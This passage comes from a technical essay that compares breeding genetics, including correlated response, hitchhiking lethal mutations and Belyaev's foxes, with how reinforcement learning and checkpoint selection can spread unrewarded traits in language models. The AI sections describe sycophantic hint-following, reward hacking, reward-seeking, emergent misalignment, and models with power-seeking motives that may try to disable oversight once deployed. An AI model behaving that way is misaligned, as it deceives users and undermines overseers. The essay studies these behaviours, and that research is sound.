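- *i* is the intensity of selection, meaning how far the chosen parents' average for *x* lies above the population's, in standard deviations of *x*.
- *h<sub>x</sub>* and *h<sub>y</sub>* are the square roots of the two heritabilities. A trait's heritability is the share of its variance that comes from the summed effects of the genes parents pass on.
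- *r<sub>g</sub>* is the genetic correlation, the correlation between the inherited parts of the two traits.
- *σ<sub>y</sub>* is the standard deviation of *y*.

The formula combines two steps. Selection raises the inherited part of *x* by *i h<sub>x</sub>*<sup>2</sup>*σ<sub>x</sub>*. For each unit of that rise, the inherited part of *y* changes by *r<sub>g</sub> h<sub>y</sub>σ<sub>y</sub>*/(*h<sub>x</sub>σ<sub>x</sub>*). Multiplying these two expressions cancels *σ<sub>x</sub>* and one factor of *h<sub>x</sub>*.

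Let *x* be milk yield and *y* the number of days between calving and the next insemination. Kadri and colleagues give heritabilities of 20–40% for milk traits and 1–10% for fertility traits, and a genetic correlation of 0.43 between these two. Take 30% and 5%, and assume a standard deviation of 30 days for the interval. If breeders keep the top 20% of animals for milk, *i* is 1.40, and

$$CR=1.40\times0.548\times0.224\times0.43\times30\approx2.2\text{ days per generation}.$$

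Selecting just as hard for a longer interval would lengthen it by *i h<sub>y</sub>*<sup>2</sup>*σ<sub>y</sub>*, or 2.1 days. Fertility is so weakly inherited that breeding for milk alone damages it about as fast as deliberately breeding for a longer interval would. Breeders can avoid this by selecting on an index that holds fertility steady.

The formula works equally well whatever produces the genetic correlation. Pleiotropy sustains the correlation across generations. If the correlation comes only from variants that happen to occur together, recombination gradually reduces it, and a ten-generation forecast based on today's *r<sub>g</sub>* will be too high. In dairy cows, the usual explanation is physiological. A high-yielding cow uses more energy at the peak of lactation than she takes in, which delays her next pregnancy. Geneticists have also traced part of the decline in fertility to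 single mutations.

### Two lethal mutations in dairy cattle

Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief was a Holstein bull born in 1962. Farmers used him in many herds through artificial insemination, and he had more than 16,000 daughters and over two million recorded great-granddaughters. By 2016 about 14% of the breed's genome came from him. His genes added an estimated $30 billion to the value of Holstein milk production. He also had one copy of a mutation in *APAF1*, a gene that embryos need in order to develop.

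Animals with one copy of the mutation survive, but embryos with two copies die. *Selected Monogenic Genetic Diseases in Holstein Cattle*, a review, gives an estimate of 525,000 spontaneous abortions worldwide over 35 years, at a cost of $420 million. The estimate is based on a carrier rate of 4.5%. Since a carrier passes the mutation to half of its offspring, both parents contribute a copy in only about one conception in 2,000, so selection for fertility had little chance to remove the mutation.

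Hitchhiking describes this case best. Breeders wanted Chief's milk genes, and the mutation came from the same bull. One of his sons, Valiant, did not inherit it and still had more than 36,000 daughters, so breeders could get the valuable ancestry without the defect. Carriers made up more than 8% of US Holsteins in the 1980s and 1990s, but 2% by 2015, after geneticists had identified the mutation and breeders had begun to select against it.

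The mutation spread with Chief's genes for high milk yield because breeders used him so heavily that his chromosomes became common faster than recombination could separate the two. This did not depend on close linkage, since genes for milk yield are scattered over many chromosomes and most of Chief's must lie far from *APAF1*. Luck also played a part, because an equally productive bull without the mutation might have taken his place. The diagnosis of hitchhiking would change if the mutation itself raised milk yield. Comparing Chief's daughters who inherited it with those who did not would come close to an intervention test, because chance decided which daughters received it.

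The case of the Nordic Red breeds is less clear. Kadri and colleagues searched for genes that affect fertility in 10,099 bulls and found a deletion of about 660,000 DNA letters that removes four genes. None of the more than 4,400 Finnish and Swedish animals they checked had the deletion on both chromosomes. They then examined about 3.2 million inseminations. When a carrier bull mated with the daughter of another carrier, the failure rate after 150 days was about five percentage points higher than in matings with non-carrier bulls.

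Yet 13% of Danish, 23% of Swedish and 32% of Finnish Red cattle carried the deletion. At the Finnish rate, random mating would give about 2.6% of embryos two copies, a far higher toll than that of Chief's mutation. Kadri and colleagues found that carriers give more milk. When they adjusted for the version of the chromosome with the deletion, the region's effects on milk and fat yield disappeared.

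They think the deletion itself probably causes both effects, because it is so large. That would make it a case of pleiotropy: selection would favour animals with one copy, and the embryo deaths would be a by-product. Such a variant tends to settle at an intermediate frequency, since the number of embryos with two copies grows with the square of its frequency. Geneticists call this balancing selection. *Balancing Selection for Deleterious Alleles in Livestock* describes a similar variant in Belgian Blue cattle, which 25% of animals carry. One copy adds muscle, while two cause stunted growth and a crooked tail.

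But Kadri and colleagues could not rule out a separate milk variant close to the deletion, and a small effect on protein yield that remained after they had allowed for the deletion suggests there may be one. If so, the deletion is a hitchhiker. *A 0.5-Mbp deletion on bovine chromosome 23 is a strong candidate*, a study of stillbirth in the same breeds, describes the spread of the deletion Kadri and colleagues studied as hitchhiking, which goes beyond the evidence. To find out, researchers would need animals that have the deletion without its usual surrounding DNA, or that DNA without the deletion. Such animals are rare because the deletion almost always comes with the same surrounding DNA. The answer matters to breeders because they could remove a hitchhiking deletion and keep the extra milk.

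### Belyaev's foxes

The foxes that Belyaev bred for tameness are the best-known example of unintended change under selection, and the hardest of these cases to classify. They developed floppy ears, spotted coats, and shorter, wider snouts. A popular explanation is pleiotropy, in which the genes that make a fox tame also affect its colouring and skeleton as it develops.

In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the ancestry of these foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada that had been breeding foxes since long before the experiment. They argued that the farm foxes already had some of the supposed side effects of tameness, and that accounts of the experiment had overstated its conclusions. If the founders already had a trait, we only need to explain why it later became more common. Spots could have hitchhiked if spotted foxes happened to be among the tamest founders. They could also have become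 common by drift in a small breeding population.

The fox experiment is therefore weaker evidence for hidden links between traits than its fame suggests. A better test would repeat the selection in several lines with different founders, alongside lines bred at random. Spots should appear in nearly all the tame lines and few of the others if pleiotropy is the cause, but in only some of the tame lines if the cause is hitchhiking or drift. Crossing tame spotted foxes with ordinary ones would also help, because if some grandchildren inherited only tameness and others only spots, a single gene could not be responsible for both.

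### Patterns that cause their own selection

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, uses a form of selection *for* to predict what training will produce. It holds that a cognitive pattern is selected to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes its own selection. The method is to work out what a pattern would make the model do, then use a causal graph to trace how those actions affect whether the pattern still influences behaviour when the model is in use. The main example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model (a second model that grades the output).

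In this scheme, seeking something that correlates with selection can help a pattern survive, but only in some cases. A pattern might, for example, aim for a high reward figure in the log files. Editing the log would not help it survive, because the log only records the reward. But if the easiest way to get a high figure is to pass the tests, the pattern makes the model pass them and is selected. Mallen and Shlegeris summarise this as "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". They add that the correlation must hold under intervention, so that acting on the correlate, or on its causes, improves the chance of selection. The widowbird's tail would meet this standard, unlike the colour of Sober's balls.

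A strict hitchhiker also fails this test, but training might still strengthen it. Suppose a model's correct answers tend to open with a compliment. An update that makes those answers more likely also makes the compliments more likely and strengthens whatever produces them, even though the reward would have been the same without the compliments.

The essay uses "implicit priors" as a catch-all for influences other than behavioural selection on which patterns a model ends up with. One is imitation of human text in pre-training. Many current models finish reinforcement learning without adopting hacks that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. Other priors favour patterns that are simple, quick to compute, or of a kind that can arise in many ways. These priors can explain why a trait was there at the start and why it survived by default. They are less suited to explaining a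 trait that increases during training because of what it accompanies, since that association is neither a starting tendency nor a cause of reward.

In comments on the essay, one reader asked whether speed belongs among these priors, since slowness should matter only if it lowers the reward. The reply was that this depends on the mechanism. A penalty for long answers is a selection pressure, but a network's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can compute in sequence, whatever the reward. Another reader objected to the argument that scheming is likely because many different long-term goals would lead to it, saying that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn. A third expected the first dangerous systems to be far from optimal, which would make the priors a better subject for study than the selection pressures. Mallen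 and Shlegeris treat fitness as "a crucial but not overriding factor".

The most serious omission commenters raised was reflection, in which a system reasons about its own aims and revises them. In a May 2026 clarification, the model's author agreed and conceded that reflection might be the main cause of AI motivations. The author also predicted that motivations will change after release as systems gain better memory and communicate more with each other, much as culture has shaped human motives.

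It also explained why motivations matter even when different ones produce the same behaviour in training. One model might pass its tests because it seeks reward, another because it seeks power later, and a third because of a bundle of narrow habits. If all three behave identically, they earn the same reward, so selection cannot distinguish between them. Selection favours the shared behaviour, and the priors or chance determine which motivation comes with it. The models behave differently only in use, when one that seeks power may try to disable its oversight and one with narrow habits probably will not.

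## Hitchhiking during reinforcement learning

Training that rewards correct answers can also spread an unrewarded habit that accompanies them, such as opening with a compliment. The size of the increase follows from an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes gene frequencies. Soubki and colleagues rederived it for language model training, then used it to track traits in a simulation and in two small language models.

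### The Price equation for a model in training

The population again consists of prompt-answer pairs, and a pair's frequency is the probability that it comes up when the model answers the test prompts. Let *s* be the pair's trait score and *ω* its probability after a training update divided by its probability before. A pair that becomes 20% more likely has an *ω* of 1.2.

E denotes an average taken with the old probabilities. E[*ω*] = 1 because multiplying each old probability by its *ω* gives the new probability, and the new probabilities add up to one. This requires that the old model could have produced every answer the new one can. A language model that samples without restriction meets this condition because it gives every possible text at least a tiny probability.

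The trait level is E[*s*] before the update and E[*ω*(*s* + Δ*s*)] after it, where Δ*s* is any change in a pair's own score. The difference is

$$\Delta T=\mathrm{E}[\omega s]-\mathrm{E}[s]+\mathrm{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathrm{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

The last step uses E[*ω*] = 1 to rewrite E[*ωs*] − E[*s*] as E[*ωs*] − E[*ω*]E[*s*], which is the covariance.

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when answers with more of the trait gain probability. E[*ω*Δ*s*] is the transmission term, which covers changes in the members themselves, such as mutations in biology. Frank (2011) notes in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that the two often oppose each other, with selection improving a trait while imperfect transmission degrades it.

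Suppose a model has four possible answers to a prompt, and an update multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong answer by 0.8.

| Answer | Probability before | Compliment (*s*) | *ω* | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with compliment | 0.40 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| Correct, without | 0.10 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Wrong, with compliment | 0.10 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
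| Wrong, without | 0.40 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The share of answers that open with a compliment rises from 50% before the update to 56% after it. The equation gives the same increase, since E[*ωs*] is 0.40 × 1.2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.56 and E[*s*] is 0.50, so the covariance is 0.06. The formula for a neutral gene variant that occurs with a beneficial one also gives this increase. Correct answers have a growth advantage of 50% over wrong ones, since 1.2/0.8 = 1.5, and the association *D* between correctness and compliments is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. The predicted gain is therefore 0.5 × 0.15/(1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.06.

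Compliments open 80% of the correct answers both before and after the update, so the whole increase in compliments comes from correct answers becoming more common. If every later update treated correct answers with and without compliments alike, compliments would level off at 80% of all answers once the model stopped making mistakes.

For traits that we can read off the text, the transmission term is zero. An answer that opens with a compliment does so whichever checkpoint wrote it, so Δ*s* is zero as long as the scoring rule stays the same. For traits measured inside the network, the term can be nonzero, because an update can change the internal activity that accompanies the same text. If *s* in the example were such a measurement, and its value for the correct answer with a compliment fell from 1 to 0.9, the transmission term would be 0.40 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.048. That would cancel most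 of the gain from selection and leave a rise of 0.012.

### A trait with no effect on the reward

To obtain a trait that certainly earned nothing, Soubki and colleagues replaced the language model with a table of 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a random quality *z*, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and its chance of earning the reward depended only on *z*. An answer had the trait if

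$$\mu+\gamma z+\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,\xi>0,$$

where *ξ* is random noise, *μ* sets how common the trait is at the start, and *γ*, between −1 and 1, sets how closely it goes with quality. All 16 answers to a prompt began equally likely. In each of 2,000 updates the program sampled eight answers to each of 64 prompts and favoured those above their group's average, a scheme called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation).

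The trait rose when *γ* was positive and fell when it was negative, although the reward improved in the same way in every case. This is hitchhiking in the strict sense, because adding or removing the trait would not change an answer's reward and, unless the correlation is perfect, the table contains good answers without the trait.

Suppose half of all answers have such a trait at the start, *γ* is 0.5, and training continues until the model always gives its best answer to each prompt. About 83% of those best answers will have the trait.

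With *γ* at zero, training would still settle on one answer for each prompt, and that answer would either have the trait or lack it. Similarly, a selective sweep makes whichever variant lay beside the new mutation more common. Over 512 prompts these chance differences average out, and the trait level would typically change by only about two percentage points. The trait rises consistently at positive *γ* because the same pairing of trait and quality recurs across hundreds of prompts.

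However, a table has no shared parameters. Each answer has its own entry, so making one answer more likely doesn't affect the answers to other prompts. The simulation shows that strict hitchhiking can happen under a standard training rule, but not how strong it is in a language model.

### Hints that are usually right

Soubki and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion parameters, on four-option arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each prompt also included a user's suggested answer. The team varied how often this hint was right, from 10% to 90%, and ran a control without hints. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0, regardless of the hint. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question. The team did three runs per condition, each with a different random seed.

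A model that guesses will agree with some wrong hints by chance. To allow for this, the team asked the model each of 512 test questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. They measured sycophancy as how often the model chose a wrong option when the hint recommended it, minus how often it chose that option when the hint recommended a different wrong one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

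The table compares the results with what a model that cannot do the arithmetic would get by copying the hint or by picking one of the other three options at random.

| Hint is right | Reward from copying | Reward from picking another option | Runs that ended up following nearly every wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1 of 3 |
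| 75% | 0.75 | 0.08 | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.03 | 2 of 3 |

Copying the hint increases reward only when the hint is right more than a quarter of the time. Five of the nine runs in those conditions ended up following wrong hints, while none of the six runs with less reliable hints did. If hint reliability made no difference, all five would fall among those nine runs only about 4% of the time. Each condition had only three runs, so the difference between one such run at 50% reliability and two at 75% means little.

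Direct selection would produce this pattern. If a model that cannot yet calculate stopped copying hints that are right 75% of the time and guessed instead, its reward would drop to about 25%. Following hints therefore raised the reward directly, as a shortcut to correct answers. It counts as hitchhiking only under the broad definition, because the reward rule does not mention hints.

Following wrong hints is closer to pleiotropy than to hitchhiking, because a single habit of copying makes the model follow both right and wrong hints. A model that cannot work out the answer cannot distinguish a right hint from a wrong one. Following right hints earned reward, so following wrong hints became common too, although it never earned any itself.

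The shortcut persisted even though models could learn a better method. Models trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the test questions correctly when no hint was present, while a model that copies hints that are right half the time scores only about 50%. GRPO may help explain why such a model keeps copying. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same question, so if the model copies the hint in all eight, they all earn the same reward and the update doesn't favour any of them. Once the model almost always copies, it rarely produces the calculated answers that training could reinforce instead.

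### Features inside the network

To study traits inside a network, Soubki and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, on grade-school word problems, again rewarding only correct answers. The traits were features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They scored each feature on an answer by its strongest activation anywhere in that answer. Of the 32,768 features, they tracked 15: the five most positively correlated with reward before training, the five most negatively correlated, and five controls with almost no correlation.

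They measured the features at layer 12 and trained only later layers, so a given answer produced the same features at every checkpoint and the transmission term stayed at zero. For each of 20 updates, they compared the change estimated from the covariance with the change observed in separately sampled answers. The two had a correlation of 0.98 across the ten features that had correlated with reward.

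The direction of the changes is more informative than this close match. Features that had correlated with correct answers before training generally became stronger, those that had correlated with wrong answers generally became weaker, and the controls mostly stayed near their starting levels. The earlier correlations therefore gave some indication of how training would change the features. The changes levelled off after three to five updates, although accuracy kept rising, from 16% in the first three training batches to 63% in the last three.

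It is unclear whether any of these features hitchhiked. The team did not identify what they represent, and some may have helped to solve the problems. Others may reflect the format of the answers. The prompt contained four worked examples, and the scoring program read the last number that the model labelled as its answer, so a model that went on to invent and answer another question would usually have lost its reward. Features active in that extra text would correlate negatively with reward and weaken quickly as the model learned to stop. To find out which features affected accuracy, researchers would have to change the features' activity directly and measure the effect.

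In another version of the experiment, the team trained every layer, so the features of a fixed answer could change too. For the five features that had been associated with correct answers, the transmission term was on average 55% as large as the observed change. For the five associated with wrong answers, it was only 2%. One feature fell by about 0.05 over the first three updates in all three runs. Selection made answers with more of this feature more likely, which alone would have raised it by about 0.10, but the feature's response to the same text weakened by about 0.15. A developer who tracked only the total change would have concluded that training had selected against the feature.

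The covariance is hard to estimate when two checkpoints are very different. Over those first three updates, some answers' probabilities changed so much that a sample of 512 was only as informative as about 6 to 12 equally weighted answers. The team therefore repeated the measurement with fresh answers from both checkpoints, and again found that selection raised the feature while transmission lowered it.

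### Accounting and forecasting

The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Price equation is an identity. It holds whatever causes the probabilities to change, so a mismatch could only have come from an error in the sampling or the calculation. The same applies to the hint experiment, where the covariances matched the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.016. Neither estimate uses the rewards. If a developer assigned rewards at random, the updates would still shift probabilities, and the covariance would still equal the change in each trait.

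Soubki and colleagues' broad definition of a hitchhiker has the same weakness. It requires only that an untargeted trait's covariances, averaged over a run, differ from zero. For a trait measured directly from the text, the covariances add up to the total change in its level, so the definition includes every untargeted trait whose level changed over the run, even by drift.

The equation also cannot forecast, because calculating *ω* requires the updated model, and once we have that model we can measure the trait directly. *On mathematical theory of selection* (2008) calls the equation "dynamically insufficient", meaning that it cannot by itself project a population forward in time, and attributes this to the equation being an identity. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* credits the point to Lewontin and explains that predicting the next covariance requires further statistics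 of the population, which in turn depend on others.

Soubki and colleagues accept this and describe their method as accounting. A forecast would need a closure, which is an assumption that expresses future covariances in terms of known quantities. The four-answer example had one built in, because it assumed that every update multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor, which common training rules do not do.

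### Which habit a run settles on

Under a standard training rule, two answers that earn the same reward can grow at different rates. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines a model with three possible behaviours, two of which earn the same high reward. Each behaviour *i* has an adjustable number *θ<sub>i</sub>*, and its probability *π<sub>i</sub>* is proportional to the exponential of that number. The update that raises the average reward fastest is

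$$\Delta\theta_i\propto\pi_i\,(R_i-\bar{R}),$$

where *R<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for behaviour *i* and *R̄* is the current average reward. Because the formula includes *π<sub>i</sub>*, whichever of the two best behaviours is already more common gets the larger boost, which widens the gap and makes the next boost more unequal still. Geodesic proves that when training proceeds in very small steps, the ratio between the two keeps growing.

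One such update to the four answers above, with a step size of 1, raises compliments from 50% to 57% of all answers and from 80% to 82% of the correct ones. An unrewarded habit therefore need not level off at 80%. Even if compliments had no association with correctness, and opened 80% of right and wrong answers alike, the same update would still raise their share slightly. This effect is absent from the simple genetic model, where two variants of equal fitness keep the same ratio except for chance.

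Real training estimates each update from a limited sample of answers, so chance affects the result. Geodesic simulated 20 runs in which the two best behaviours began equally likely. The runs ended with very different results, depending on which behaviour came up early by chance. Larger batches with smaller steps reduced these differences. The same process may explain why some runs in the hint experiment settled on copying while others under the same conditions did not.

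A model's starting point can affect what it learns even when one behaviour earns more reward than another. In another simulation, Geodesic compared a faithful way of doing a task, which succeeds 80% of the time, with a hack that always succeeds. If both were equally likely at the start, the model learned to hack. If the hack was rare enough at the start, the model learned the faithful method first, but prolonged training still moved it to the hack. When updates were sampled, a run could still learn the hack first if it happened to sample it early.

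The same arithmetic applies to motives that produce the same behaviour in training. Geodesic simulated runs that began with different mixtures of aligned and misaligned motives. The runs' training curves were indistinguishable, but only the run that began with mostly aligned motives produced good behaviour in new situations. Geodesic also cites an experiment in which Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) built language models with known mixtures of behaviours and found that reinforcement learning could produce a similar result.

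Geodesic cautions that toy models do not prove that language models behave this way, and proposes an experiment. A researcher would first train a model to show an irrelevant habit while doing a task, such as calling code bugs "goblins" in its reasoning, and then check whether the habit survives reinforcement learning that neither rewards nor punishes it. Varying how often the habit appears at the start would test whether its initial frequency affects the result. To test hitchhiking in the strict sense, the researcher would also have to vary how much more often the habit appears in correct answers than in wrong ones.

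### Reward-seeking and varied training

Developers train models on many kinds of task at once, and a trait that appears with success on one kind may appear with failure on another. If compliments appear with correct answers in arithmetic but with wrong ones in programming, the reinforcement and the penalty for complimenting may cancel out. Training on varied tasks should therefore weaken accidental links between traits and reward, though it may strengthen a habit that helps on every kind of task.

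*Physics of RL*, an essay that builds on the behavioural selection model, examines one such habit. A reward-seeker is a model that habitually reasons about how to obtain reward and acts accordingly. In each environment, meaning each type of training task, the model's expected reward is

$$pS+(1-p)L,$$

where *p* is the probability that it reasons about reward, *S* is its average reward when it does, and *L* is its average reward when it does not. While *S* exceeds *L*, training raises *p*. But training also raises *L*, as the model learns the task itself. If *L* catches up while reward-seeking is still rare, the advantage disappears and reward-seeking stays rare.

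Training on more environments can favour reward-seeking over task skill. Suppose that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over to the rest, while task skill does not. Each added environment then speeds up the growth of reward-seeking everywhere, but the model still has to learn each task separately. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to outcompete task skill. *Physics of RL* finds that this relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot.

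Reward-seeking spreads here by direct selection, because it raises the reward wherever *S* exceeds *L*. The result depends heavily on what carries over between tasks. One commenter observed that arithmetic probably generalises well too, without being a form of reward-seeking, and another observed that the model assumes no drawback to acquiring a skill. The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that reward-seeking is a single quantity, and recommends testing the model on small language models in which researchers can measure or set each quantity.

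Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. The covariance in the Price equation does not identify these pressures. Teun van der Weij and six coauthors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework across reinforcement-learning pipelines and models.

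### Traits that spread through shared internals

Some traits spread to prompts on which the developer gave no reward. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described "emergent misalignment". As Soubki and colleagues summarise it, training a model on one narrow undesirable behaviour led it to show broader ones outside the training task. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found in the same year that learning to exploit flaws in the reward could also have this effect.

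Soubki and colleagues propose hitchhiking as another route to emergent misalignment. Their experiments do not test this, because they measured hint-following on the same kind of arithmetic question they used in training. A shared cause, as in pleiotropy, would also explain why training a narrow behaviour produces broader ones. If they depend on the same computations inside the model, an update that strengthens one will strengthen the others.

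The Price equation does not distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a model trained only on arithmetic goes from agreeing with 20% of users' mistakes about travel plans to agreeing with 25%. These flattering answers have an *ω* of 1.25, so the covariance is 0.20 × 1.25 − 0.20 = 0.05. The whole change appears in the selection term, even though no answer about travel was scored during training.

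Desirable traits can also spread beyond their training tasks. OpenAI found in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction), improved models on several alignment benchmarks. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce this without knowing the details of OpenAI's training data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, for 100 updates, each with 32 prompts and 16 answers per prompt. The beneficial traits also improved in subjects left out of the training. The model did better on alignment benchmarks and was more resistant to prompts that assigned it a hostile persona.

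The reward targeted these traits directly, so their rise in training was not hitchhiking. Their spread to other tests suggests a shared cause inside the model, although some of the benchmarks may measure the same traits in another form. Samyani and Jozdien found a much weaker effect in the other models they tried, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for these models, and that newer models had less room to improve. It is also possible that traits that occur together in one model are less closely linked in another.

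A researcher could distinguish a shared cause from hitchhiking by starting with a model that flatters users in half of its correct arithmetic answers and half of its wrong ones, then rewarding only correctness. Flattery would be uncorrelated with the reward. If flattery still increased on travel questions across repeated runs, a shared cause would be the more likely explanation.

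## Choosing one checkpoint: the argument and its premises

Reinforcement learning changes how flattering a model is. Choosing among finished checkpoints only determines which of their levels of flattery users receive. Apicella and colleagues define the procedure formally. If a run saves the parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_E$, and $v(D,\theta_k)$ is the score of checkpoint *k* on a held-out dataset *D*, the developer keeps checkpoint

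$$k^{*}=\arg\max_{k}\,v(D,\theta_k),$$

which is the one with the highest score. An unscored trait does not appear in this formula. The argument that the choice favours such a trait anyway has five premises:

1. The candidates differ in the trait.
2. Among the candidates, the trait correlates positively with what the score measures.
3. The score does not count against the trait enough to offset this correlation.
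4. The differences in score are real, and do not come only from the luck of the test questions.
5. The developer uses the winner whole.

If all five premises hold, the released model will on average have more of the trait than a candidate picked at random. Much weaker assumptions are enough to conclude that the choice will not remove the trait. For example, if flattery has no correlation with the score, the winner will on average be as flattering as the average candidate in the pool.

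### How far a choice moves a trait

The size of the effect depends mainly on the correlation. Suppose there are *N* independent candidates whose scores *x* and trait levels *y* follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *ρ*. Each candidate's trait level is then

$$y=\mu_y+\rho\,\sigma_y\,\frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}+\varepsilon,$$

where *μ* and *σ* are means and standard deviations, and *ε* is the part of the trait that the score does not predict. The developer takes the candidate with the largest *x*. Since this choice depends only on the scores, *ε* still averages zero for the winner. The fraction is the winner's lead over the average score in standard deviations. Its expected value, *e*(*N*), is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected shift in the trait is therefore

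$$\mathrm{E}[y_{\text{winner}}]-\mu_y=\rho\,\sigma_y\,e(N).$$

Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, uses this result to speed up database searches and credits it to the statisticians David and Galambos. The last three columns of the table give the shift, measured in standard deviations of the trait.

| Candidates | *e*(*N*) | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.8 |
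|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.01 |

If flattery has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and a correlation of 0.3 with the aggregate score, choosing the highest-scoring of ten candidates raises expected flattery by 2.8 points. Adding more candidates has a diminishing effect. *Sampling with Costs* (Skufca and ben-Avraham, 2015) gives an expected maximum of 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 candidates and only 2.38 for 70.

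The breeders' formula for a correlated response, *i h<sub>x</sub>h<sub>y</sub>r<sub>g</sub>σ<sub>y</sub>*, has the same form. The heritabilities drop out here because a copied checkpoint keeps its entire trait level, whereas a cow passes on only part of what makes her differ from the herd. The selection intensity *i* also needs correcting when there are few candidates. *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple* uses 1.76 for keeping the best tenth of the candidates, which is correct for a very large population, but the figure for keeping the best one of ten is 1.54. *Optimization of family sizes in sets of crosses* explains that the large-population formula overestimates the effect of selection in small groups.

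The formula gives an average over many choices, and a single winner can differ widely from it. With *ρ* = 0.3 and ten candidates, the winner's trait level has a standard deviation of 0.97*σ<sub>y</sub>*, about twice the expected shift. Roughly a third of winners would have less of the trait than the average candidate. A researcher would need to repeat the procedure about 35 times with fresh candidates to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

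In the invented run of ten checkpoints, flattery had a mean of 29%, a standard deviation of 6 points and a correlation of 0.82 with the score. The formula predicts a flattery rate of about 37% for the winner, whose actual rate was 40%. By this estimate, about 8 of the winner's 11 points above the mean were associated with its high score, and the other 3 were due to chance.

The normal distribution is only an approximation. If scores have a ceiling, the winner's lead is smaller. For example, when scores are spread evenly over a fixed range, the best of ten is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for normal scores. Skufca and ben-Avraham show that when extreme values are common, the expected maximum can grow much faster with *N* than it does for normal scores. The relation between trait and score may also be curved. If flattery rises with the score among weak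 checkpoints but falls among the strongest, the winner can flatter less than most even though the overall correlation is positive.

### The limits of the pool

The shift is proportional to *σ<sub>y</sub>*, so it is small for a trait that varies little between checkpoints. If the ten checkpoints' rates of flattery had a standard deviation of half a point, a correlation of 0.3 would raise the rate by less than a quarter of a point. Differences in the score don't prove that the trait varies too. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* found a median gap of 3.5 percentage points in accuracy between the best and worst checkpoints of a run, but did not measure any unscored trait.

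A developer choosing from a pool of checkpoints can only get a level of a trait that one of them already has. In the invented run, the least flattering checkpoint agreed with 20% of wrong answers, so no selection method could have achieved a lower rate, and getting 20% would have meant releasing the checkpoint with the lowest score. If every candidate has a trait, the chosen one has it too, and the developer needs different training or different candidates to get rid of it.

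Some traits are either present or absent, such as a hidden response to a particular phrase. If a share *p* of independent candidates has the trait, the chance that at least one of *N* has it is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

For *p* = 0.1 and *N* = 10, this comes to 65%, which is the highest possible chance that the winner has the trait. The chance is this high only if candidates with the trait always beat those without it. If the trait makes no difference to the ranking, the chance is 10%. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and candidates with the trait score one standard deviation higher on average, the chance is about 29%.

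A more general limit comes from research on best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. The same mathematics applies to independent candidate models. Researchers measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average natural logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, where the new probabilities supply the weights for the average. Its unit is the nat. Many papers used the formula

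$$\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

as the exact divergence between the winner's distribution and that of a single candidate. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. For ten candidates the bound is 1.40 nats, and for a hundred it is 3.62.

Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which earns a reward. The best of *n* answers is the rewarded one with probability 1 − 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, the same formula as for a yes-or-no trait with *p* = 1/2. The divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), however large *n* is, because a probability of one half can at most double. The bound is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice. Two training runs practically never end with identical parameters, so for independent models the bound should be close to the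 true divergence unless many models tie on the score.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives similar bounds for other measures of distance. One family of these bounds implies that choosing the best of *N* can make an outcome at most *N* times as likely. A defect that training produces in one model in a thousand therefore has at most a 1% chance of appearing in the best of ten, however strongly it correlates with the score.

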